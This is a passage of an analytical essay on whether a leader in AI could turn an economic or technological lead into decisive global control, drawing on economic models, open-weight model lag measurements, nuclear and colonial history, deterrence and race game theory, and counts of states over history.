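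A single company would find it harder. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. To exceed that in the nine months before its rivals caught up, a company that began with $1 trillion would need to double its holdings every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after general AI arrived, and at that rate $1 trillion would become $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the relevant moment was the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much stronger. He therefore raised his estimate of the company's chances, though he still considers success unlikely.

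### A model in which copying competes with compounding

Davidson starts from an equation without diffusion, then asks how much diffusion would invalidate it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, combines diffusion and the feedback that widens a lead in one model. RAND uses the title's phrase for a regime in which feedback between technology, deployment and investment keeps widening the economic gap between leader and follower, until nothing the follower can do would close it in time to matter.

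The model has a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. It tracks three gaps between them: technology (Δx, how good each side's AI is), deployment (Δz, how widely each side uses AI) and hardware (Δh, how much AI each side has the machines to run). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

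change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's initial advantages, which last for a set number of months and then fade. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A λx of −0.14 means that copying halves the technology gap about every five years if nothing else acts on it. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can catch up. Other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Deployment improves technology through experience (β), and better technology encourages deployment (ρ). A shortage of hardware holds deployment back (τ). Δy is the income gap, and μ is how much of a higher income goes into more hardware.

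The income gap, Δy, combines the gaps in capital, technology and deployment. It equals Δx + Δz when investment responds immediately to higher productivity, and takes longer to open when investment responds slowly.

Once the head start is over, the gaps shrink or grow depending on the strength of these links. If hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, the leader pulls away when

βρ > λxλz

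The left side is the strength of the loop from deployment to technology and back, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap loses a fifth of its size every year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap gains back only half of what it loses, and both shrink. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap gains more than it loses and grows by 10% a year. So a lead can grow even though followers are constantly copying the technology. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it can happen without an intelligence explosion.

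When hardware is scarce, a different loop takes over. Income pays for hardware, the hardware allows more deployment, experience from deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income. With λx and λh negative and investment responding quickly, this loop widens the lead if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this model, a shortage of chips can help the leader pull further ahead, because the richer side can buy its way out of the shortage sooner. But the loop needs very heavy investment. With λx and λh both at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, a level of investment Sytsma compares to wartime mobilization, β has to exceed only 0.2. With μ at 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, but the model caps it at 1. The lowest μ in the model, 0.003, reflects what the world was spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. At that level, the loop could widen a lead only if the technology gap would otherwise take more than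 twenty years to halve.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with fast and slow investment, and each simulated 20 years. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the lead faded and the percentage in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's.

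| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 52.8 | 22.2 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 56.6 | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 62.0 | 20.2 | 58.4 |

About a fifth of the runs converged, whatever the length of the head start, because whether a lead grows or fades depends on the feedback. A longer head start did make a hundredfold gap more common. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. The leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, which few people would call dominance.

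A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Of the 2,024 runs that reached this gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop, and two through the flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produced such a gap by itself because rapid deployment soon ran into a shortage of hardware.

The shares in the table depend on how often Sytsma's simulations assumed a self-reinforcing technology gap. The simulations drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws assumed such a gap. The shares are therefore not probabilities, and they don't mean that AI has a roughly even chance of producing an overwhelming economic leader.

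Sytsma does not report how often each kind of run reached a hundredfold gap, but the published counts allow a rough calculation. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λx, and only 82 of those (about 5%) did. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a one-in-ten chance would therefore get a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases, instead of the half that the simulations produced. That figure still depends on arbitrary ranges for the other quantities. Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1 because no evidence exists about their size. Sytsma describes the results as conditional and not as a forecast.

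The upper limit of 0.50 is also weakly supported. Sytsma started from an estimate by Eth and Davidson that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and supposed that automated research would make this four times faster. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress would count toward general technological quality and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying, although how much survives copying is the question in dispute. The result is 0.53, rounded down. This is also a speed at which the leader pulls away, while λx multiplies the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

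The result also depends on the form of the equations. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. With λx at 0.5 and nothing else acting, a leader 1.5 times ahead would be 2.25 times ahead after 17 months, 5 times after 33 months and 26 times after 50. Sytsma notes that if followers found it easier to catch up the further behind they were, the gap would settle at some very large size instead of growing forever. That kind of catch-up is plausible, since Japan and China grew fast partly because they had so much to copy.

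### Whether a late response can work

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy package, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips, hardware and the means of expanding. Another, ecosystem containment, limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

When λx was positive, even the strongest denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of cases, and otherwise delayed it by 1.3 years on average. Containment prevented it in fewer than 1% of cases. When λx was not positive, strong denial prevented the gap in 92.8% of cases and medium denial in 67.5%, though these figures come from only about eighty runs. Strong containment prevented it in 19.3%.

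The contrast is partly due to how strong Sytsma made the policies. The strongest denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx that starts at 0.3 is still 0.24 afterwards, and the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do far better, if anyone could devise one. The advantage of acting early depends less on that choice, because the feedback adds less to a small gap. When strong denial began well before the fivefold mark, it prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the cases with a positive λx.

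Sytsma's model is about income and leaves out alliances, military force and loss of control over AI. Sytsma takes no position on whether an economic advantage of this kind would bring political or military dominance.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In both models, the outcome depends largely on how much of what the leader discovers stays with the leader. In his 2019 argument about slow takeoffs, Kokotajlo used a toy model in which projects discover ideas and either keep them private or let everybody use them. Each project can build on all the public ideas plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. Since a project makes discoveries faster when it has more ideas to build on, the leading project's stock of private ideas should also grow faster than anyone else's.

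He thought a leader could keep secrets for long enough. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not get the bomb until years after the United States. He also thought a leader could survive without selling its discoveries, since DeepMind's parent company had been covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. Christiano objected that a project which refused to sell would soon have less money for computers than its competitors. In a booming economy, even a rich backer would fall behind companies that sold their technology and reinvested the proceeds.

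Some months later Kokotajlo found a different mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 private ideas, and the world adds 100 public ones a year. A follower that relies on public ideas will need a year to have as many ideas as the leader has now. If the world adds 1,000 a year instead, the follower will need only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need ten times as many private ideas.

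Kokotajlo compared this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows, but the second still passes every point the same number of seconds after the first. If nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both, the distance grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for public research. So if a leader makes only a small part of the world's progress, its lead in time will shorten automatically as progress speeds up.

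He concluded that the original argument had failed and came close to supporting the opposite view, at least when many projects share in the takeoff. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain one. He also still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research.

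Kokotajlo and Davidson later disagreed about that last point. Kokotajlo argued that if the leader's machines worked a hundred times faster than people, foreign engineers would still need months to take its products apart, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, either slightly older systems or ones bought from the leader. Kokotajlo accepted that copying could keep pace if other countries had comparable systems, but he doubted they would have them in time.

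### How far behind the followers are

People can now measure how soon others get comparable systems, at least for today's AI. The most useful comparison is with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A follower with enough computers never has to be further behind than the best open-weight model, even without spies or researchers of its own.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The Kimi models come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, so the shorter lag is also some indication of the gap between Chinese and American AI.

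Other measures give somewhat longer lags. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average at four months on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from METR's task-length data, meaning the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. That lead is useful to a business but far smaller than Sytsma's hundredfold gap.

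The lag is longer in some abilities that matter for power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about as capable in cyber as the closed leaders had been half a year or more earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported in August 2026 that the British government's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in the same field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Perhaps followers catch up first on the best-known tests because they train for those, in which case the general indices make them look closer than they are.

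The leading closed laboratories are probably nearer to one another than to the open-weight developers. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on one widely used index on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. The other three closed models therefore trailed the leader by less than the best open-weight model did, so the companies with models in the top four places were probably within about three or four months of each other in general ability.

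Even that ranking is not clear-cut. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish in July, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. A leader with a commanding advantage would not lose a third of these tests, even though Moonshot had reason to publish the ones its model did well on.

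These lags could understate the lead in two ways. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that the lags measure how long ago a closed model reached the follower's present score, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. If the remaining nine points are harder to gain than the earlier ones, the follower will need more than 3.4 months to catch up to that score. The comparisons also cover only released models, so a laboratory that keeps its best system to itself is further ahead than they show.

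The history of these lags is a rough test of Kokotajlo's correction. If leads shorten automatically when general progress speeds up, followers should have been getting closer, and over several years they did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that open-weight models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about sixteen months after its release. DeepSeek V3 came close to matching GPT-4o that December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

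Since then the trend has been less clear. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026, and the gap on its index widened slightly, from 7 points to 8. Raschka's figure of 93 days is about three months again, but it comes from a different method. Since progress accelerated over the same period, even a constant lag now means a larger difference in ability. That would be a little worse for the followers than Kokotajlo's corrected model predicts, but the changes are too small, and the methods too different, to put much weight on it.

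None of the measurements shows that λx is positive. A steady gap could mean that copying is offsetting the leaders' larger budgets, in which case λx would be negative. Only a gap that widened for years, without growth in the leaders' spending advantage, would suggest that better AI was making the lead self-reinforcing.

The lags also reflect choices that companies and governments could reverse. Moonshot and Amazon publish their models voluntarily. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one, so the large official effort that Davidson thinks a leader would need does not yet cover them. It does cover chips, and a country that can download a model three months behind the best still needs machines to run it at scale. If export controls keep those machines scarce, access to hardware could determine which economy grows faster even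 while the technology gap stays small.

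## Turning a lead into control, and what rivals can do

Even an enormous economic lead does not give a country control over a government that can do it serious harm. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, ten times the gap that Sytsma treated as an overwhelming lead. But the United States failed to stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, and has been unable to disarm it since.

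To gain control, a leader has to disarm or deter the states that could hurt it and prevent them from developing anything that would restore their power, and it has to finish before they react. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* turns this into a test. An actor passes if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it keeps developing, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. Pimpale added willingness to Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage because a weapon that a government would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as decisive for it.

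Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning a lead into control. They deter because a country can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Pimpale describes three ways an attacker can undermine this: destroying the other side's weapons first, making its leaders unable or unwilling to order retaliation, and making retaliation harmless with shelters and missile defences.

The last two have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has N warheads, an attack destroys each with probability q, and defences stop each survivor with probability m. Then

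expected warheads that get through = N(1 − q)(1 − m)

If a rival has 1,000 warheads and the leader's attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, an average of ten will get through if the leader has no defences, and the chance that none does is about one in 23,000. Defences that stop 90% of the surviving warheads reduce the average to one, but there is still a 63% chance that at least one arrives. A leader would need both its attack and its defences to work far better than this to expect to escape unharmed.

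This calculation treats the fate of each warhead as independent, which may overstate the defender's chances, because a single advance could expose a whole class of weapons at once. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of missile submarines, which deter only while they are hard to find. As an illustration rather than a forecast, it supposes that AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030. The following decade would then bring a century of progress at the old pace, while navies would still be launching submarines designed for that pace.

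The leader would also have to put its discoveries to use in its armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the closest any state has come to being the sole owner of a technology that might have let it rule the rest.

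The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948, by the historian David Alan Rosenberg's count. The military stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and kill as many as 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the Soviet dead in the Second World War. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

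The American government tried to turn its lead into an international authority. In June 1946 its delegate to the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an agency that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with the mines. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and wanted to keep its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the American and Soviet governments never agreed. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and the nine bombs the United States had gave him little reason to abandon it.

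Others wanted to use the monopoly more directly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Pimpale notes that several senior officers favoured a preventive war in the early Cold War, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The monopoly also gave Washington little leverage in a crisis. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the Americans supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none of the bombers could carry an atomic bomb.

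They also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A leader that overestimates its lead has less reason to act while it still can.

The shortage of bombs explains much of this, so the monopoly is only a weak test of what a larger advantage would do. The 1950s are a better test of willingness, because by then the United States had far more weapons than the Soviet Union and could deliver them more reliably. Eisenhower still rejected a preventive war. Pimpale quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". A leader able to disarm its rivals without killing millions would not face that objection, so the American record is less informative about AI if such a method exists.

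The US nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, while measurable leads in AI today last about three to seven months. An AI leader would therefore have to build up its means of coercion many times faster than the United States built bombs.

### The Spanish conquests

Writers on superintelligence often cite European conquests as a counterexample. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Kokotajlo discussed such conquests at greater length in a 2020 essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean. He concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategic cunning can sometimes conquer a region with vastly more people and resources.

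Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By November he was holding the emperor Moctezuma hostage in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. The following June the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out and killed several hundred of them. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous troops, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. He took the city after a siege of almost three months.

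So the Spaniards had won the city by arms and cunning, and lost it again, before the epidemic. Their 900 men probably could not have besieged it without allies. But the Tlaxcalans had first fought the Spaniards and joined them after failing to destroy them, so technology helped the Spaniards win the allies who did most of the fighting.

Disease explains less of what happened in Peru. In November 1532 Pizarro's 168 men captured the emperor Atahualpa from among several thousand followers in one afternoon, without losing a man. Atahualpa had just won a civil war that followed the death of his father, who may have died of smallpox, though historians dispute this. The war left many people ready to side with the Spaniards. Four years later, fewer than 200 Spaniards, together with local allies, held Cuzco against an Inca army of tens of thousands.

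Conquest was much slower where there was no emperor to capture. The last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile held Spain off for most of the colonial period. Even in Peru, an Inca state in the mountains lasted until 1572. So the cases support a narrower conclusion than Kokotajlo's. A moderate technological lead was enough to seize a centralized empire when many of its subjects wanted it to fall, and epidemics then made the empire much easier to keep.

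A leader in AI might well find allies inside rival countries, and might recruit them better than Cortés did. But the conquistadors could lose a city and come back a year later, because no Aztec army could reach Spain. A nuclear power could retaliate against the leader's own territory, so a failed attempt to disarm it might leave no second chance.

### Whether the first project would become a government

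Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one organization might come to rule without intending to. If the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) can make it obey, the project has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then also control the successors that the AGI helps to build.

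If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board's machines would be so far ahead that the project might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop competing projects by persuasion, sabotage or force. It could also give power back, for example by publishing its models. Either way, one organization would for a while decide what happened to everybody else. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative and presents the note as unfinished. It expects the outcome to depend on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project relies on outside suppliers.

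Under this argument, other actors could check the project if they moved quickly, and how much time they would have depends on how the project tries to gain control. By Davidson's figures for a single company, outgrowing everyone else would take many months even at a very fast pace. Sabotage and persuasion need far less industry, so the project would have to rely on them for protection until it had built an army.

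A private company is the least likely candidate to turn a lead into control. Its government starts with far more force, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over, or threaten to, once the danger is clear. Davidson's article for Forethought describes how a company might try to avoid this. It could use impressive demonstrations to attract investment, buy up most of the world's AI chips, and then lobby, fight antitrust cases and make the government dependent on its services. He still expects the government to have very strong national-security reasons to step in. A small group that controlled the company could get around this by also taking over the government and staffing it with obedient machines.

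A state project has no government above it, but foreign governments can threaten war, or withhold parts that chip factories need, unless it gives them access to the model. A coalition is less vulnerable to such threats because it has more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain, and leaves fewer potential enemies outside. Forethought therefore considers a coalition the hardest to stop and a company the easiest.

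A coalition also has to act as one agent. Forethought recommends including several governments partly because each could oppose the others if one turned authoritarian, but members could also block the coalition from disarming anybody. A coalition strong enough to rule the world may be too divided to do it unless its members agree to a common authority. Countries outside the coalition might also steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack before the coalition is ready, so Forethought wants to offer them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

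### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson also argues that a leader could gain control without attacking anyone. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collects the rest would control nearly all the energy in the solar system.

The effect on the balance between countries depends on whether the race for space is winner-takes-all. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw what was at stake and hurried to claim theirs. The countries' relative sizes would then stay the same. But claiming space could still make a temporary lead permanent. If a country had 90% of world output because of better technology, the others would eventually catch up once it reached the limits of technology. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system by then, matching its technology would no longer close the gap.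 Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% could claim much more than its share.

A lead could turn into control because a single country might control access to space. In November 2026, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. The venture-capital firm a16z counts fourteen organizations that launched several orbital rockets in 2025, including six Chinese and four American ones. Rivals can therefore reach orbit, but with much less cargo.

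A country with that much launch capacity might be able to shut the others out of orbit. The American missile-defence programme, Golden Dome, includes plans for interceptors in orbit, which might be able to hit a rising rocket as well as a rising missile. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea of orbital interceptors to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s scheme. Brilliant Pebbles needed a great many satellites, because a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, and launching them all was extremely demanding at the time. Cheap launches remove much of that difficulty.

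Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers at them from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. Interceptors alone are also a poor defence against a large arsenal. Deaile argues in *Missile Defense Reimagined* that Golden Dome may offer limited protection against rogue states. But if a major power fired 1,000 warheads, defences that stopped 90% would let 100 through.

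The race might instead be decided in space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, considers a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The first collectors would power asteroid mining, which would supply material for more collectors. The post estimates that the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that noticed four years late would need to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. Collectors placed closer to the sun could also shade everyone else's, which makes a stable division among several owners less likely.

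This first-mover advantage is probably smaller than it sounds. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the leading American cloud companies spent several hundred billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025, so a major power could afford $40 billion, although manufacturing and launching so much equipment at once might be harder. One commenter on the post objected that every faction with the necessary machines would start immediately, because waiting a year would be ruinous. Another compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith beside a gigafactory, and thought nobody could close that gap in secret. According to the post, secrecy has only about a 20% chance of working, and wouldn't work for long. Davidson suggested in the same discussion that Earth has so much room for growth that one country might get far ahead before anyone built much in space.

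### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that expects to lose the race can sabotage the leader before it wins. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert interference and escalate through cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because every leading state would know this, none would make the attempt. The proposal assumes that AI projects are easy to damage, and Pimpale agrees that at present they are.

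For a rival, sabotage is worthwhile if

(P0 − P1) × L > K

Here P0 is the chance that the leader gains control if left alone, P1 is the chance after sabotage, L is what the rival loses by being dominated, and K is what it loses by carrying out the sabotage, including through any retaliation. If sabotage lowers the chance from 30% to 20%, the rival should attack only when it expects to lose less than a tenth as much from the attack as it would from being dominated. An attack that only delays the leader leaves P1 close to P0, unless the rival can use the delay to catch up.

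Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When AI improves gradually, the country behind gains little by attacking, because waiting will not do it unacceptable harm. Attacking first becomes much more attractive if crossing a threshold brings a sudden decisive advantage. MAIM therefore works best when progress comes in sudden jumps. Progress has been continuous so far, which leaves a rival no obvious moment to carry out its threat.

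The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weakest here. A government threatens nuclear retaliation for an attack on its own territory, which it can recognize. Under MAIM, it has to attack first, based on a judgment about where another country's research is heading, and that research may look much like ordinary commercial work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

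Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely mainly on resilience. They advise the United States to make its AI industry hard to cripple and to develop counters to whatever new weapons an opponent's AI makes possible, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slow it down. If that succeeded, coming second would be survivable, and both sides would have less reason to attack or to hurry. In terms of the four steps to a takeover, the strategy is meant to make a lead less likely to become control, whichever side has it.

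The two strategies work against each other, because rivals can no longer use the threat of sabotage to deter an AI industry that can withstand an attack. If the United States became resilient first, and its opponents could not counter its weapons, it would be in a better position to dominate them. Resilience makes a single winner less likely only if several powers have it.

### When both sides race

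Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would both choose to hurry. In their model, exactly one of the countries will build AGI. That country receives a payoff of A and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. Each country either accelerates, by spending less effort on reducing risk, or keeps to a cautious pace. If at least one accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one does, the cautious country still has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than a half. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, when

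(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 24. If c is 10, both countries race and each expects 50, although each would expect 60 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 30, caution becomes stable, because a country that raced alone would expect 54 rather than 60. Racing is also stable, because a country that stays cautious while the other races expects 6, against 30 if it races too. The two would then need a way to reassure each other, and Abraham and colleagues stress methods of verification.

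They also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. If p is the chance that it doesn't, and each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

C is what each country earns per round from ordinary AI progress while both are cautious, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone. With the first set of numbers, the bracketed term is 14. For restraint to hold, C must exceed F by about 1.6 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 14 if the chance is 50%. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, and harder still if racing earns more in the meantime. The threat of a permanent race can also keep both sides cautious, provided that mutual caution earns more than mutual racing and AGI is far enough away.

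The model assumes the size of the winner's advantage, so it can't show whether the winner would gain control. It does show how much depends on what governments believe about that. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants considered what to do if China reached AGI before any American company. How seriously they took options that could destabilize relations with China depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first. Governments that mistakenly believe the winner takes everything could therefore start the conflict they expect.

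Neither country in that model can attack the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) adds this possibility and finds that both sides sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Mutual sabotage would slow both projects, making a runaway leader less likely but increasing the risk of war.

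### When progress is hidden

Rivals can threaten to sabotage the leader only if they can notice its progress in time. Nuclear programmes were hard to hide because they needed enormous plants, and a test released material that aircraft could collect. Pruet and colleagues point out that science has always needed many people and a lot of money, which gave other countries some idea of what was going on. A data centre is easy to see, but a discovery that machines make inside it may be almost impossible to detect from outside.

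Secrecy also causes problems for the leader. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work when everyone knows about them, such as nuclear missiles, from those that rivals could neutralize if they found out. The owner of a public capability can threaten to use it and may never have to. A covert capability is no use for threats, so its owner gains nothing without using it, and Pimpale therefore expects it to do more harm. The owner would also be tempted to act at the first workable opportunity, before competitors caught up. Rivals who understand this have to treat every secret project as a possible surprise attack, which raises their estimate of P0 and makes them more likely to sabotage a project that was no threat to them.

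A discovery in mathematics is especially easy to hide because it needs no factory or test site. Britain's early work on public-key cryptography, which Pruet and colleagues cite, stayed secret for years. If a company's machines found a way to break the codes that protect messages and payments, the company could keep it secret while other countries went on trusting their systems.

Breaking codes would help a leader spy on its rivals and perhaps sabotage them, but it would not disarm a nuclear power. The advantage would shrink once other countries noticed and changed their systems.

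## What five thousand years of political history show

If no AI leader turns its advantage into control, political units could still merge over the centuries until only one remained. Bostrom expects a singleton partly because political units have grown larger over history. Researchers have measured that trend over about five thousand years, and several have calculated when it would produce a single world state.

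### Counting states

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, and has since fallen to 193. Most of the half million were single villages. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (2024) puts the number five thousand years ago only in the tens of thousands, while Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, suggested it might have been as high as a million, assuming each group controlled about 100 square kilometres. Nobody recorded which villages and hunting bands were independent, so these early totals are guesses.

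A plain count also gives Russia the same weight as Nauru. Political scientists avoid this with the effective number of states,

N = 1/Σp²

where p is each state's share of the world's land or people, and Σ means adding up over all states. If three states hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the land, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, so N is about 2.6. Three equal states would give exactly 3, and one state with everything would give 1. If a province with 1% of the land broke away from the smallest of the three, the count would rise from 3 to 4, but N would rise only from 2.63 to 2.66.

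Taagepera measured the areas of states on historical maps and took most of his population figures from an atlas of population history. N fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995 when calculated by land area, and from about a thousand to 15 when calculated by population. Small states hardly affect N once there are some large ones, so gaps in the later records matter little, but the early values depend heavily on the guess about villages.

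The largest state of each period has also taken up more of the world's land, as Taagepera's measurements show. The percentages leave out Antarctica.

| State | Date | Area (million km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | about 3000 BC | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Achaemenid Persia | about 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% |
| Islamic Caliphate | 720 | 11.1 | 8% |
| Mongol Empire | 1309 | 24 | 18% |
| British Empire | 1920 | 35.5 | 27% |
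| Russia | 1995 | 17.1 | 13% |

### Extending the curve to one state

Taagepera assumed that the effective number falls by a constant percentage each year, and fitted these curves, with t as the year AD:

N by land = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

N by population = 31 × e^(−0.0008t)

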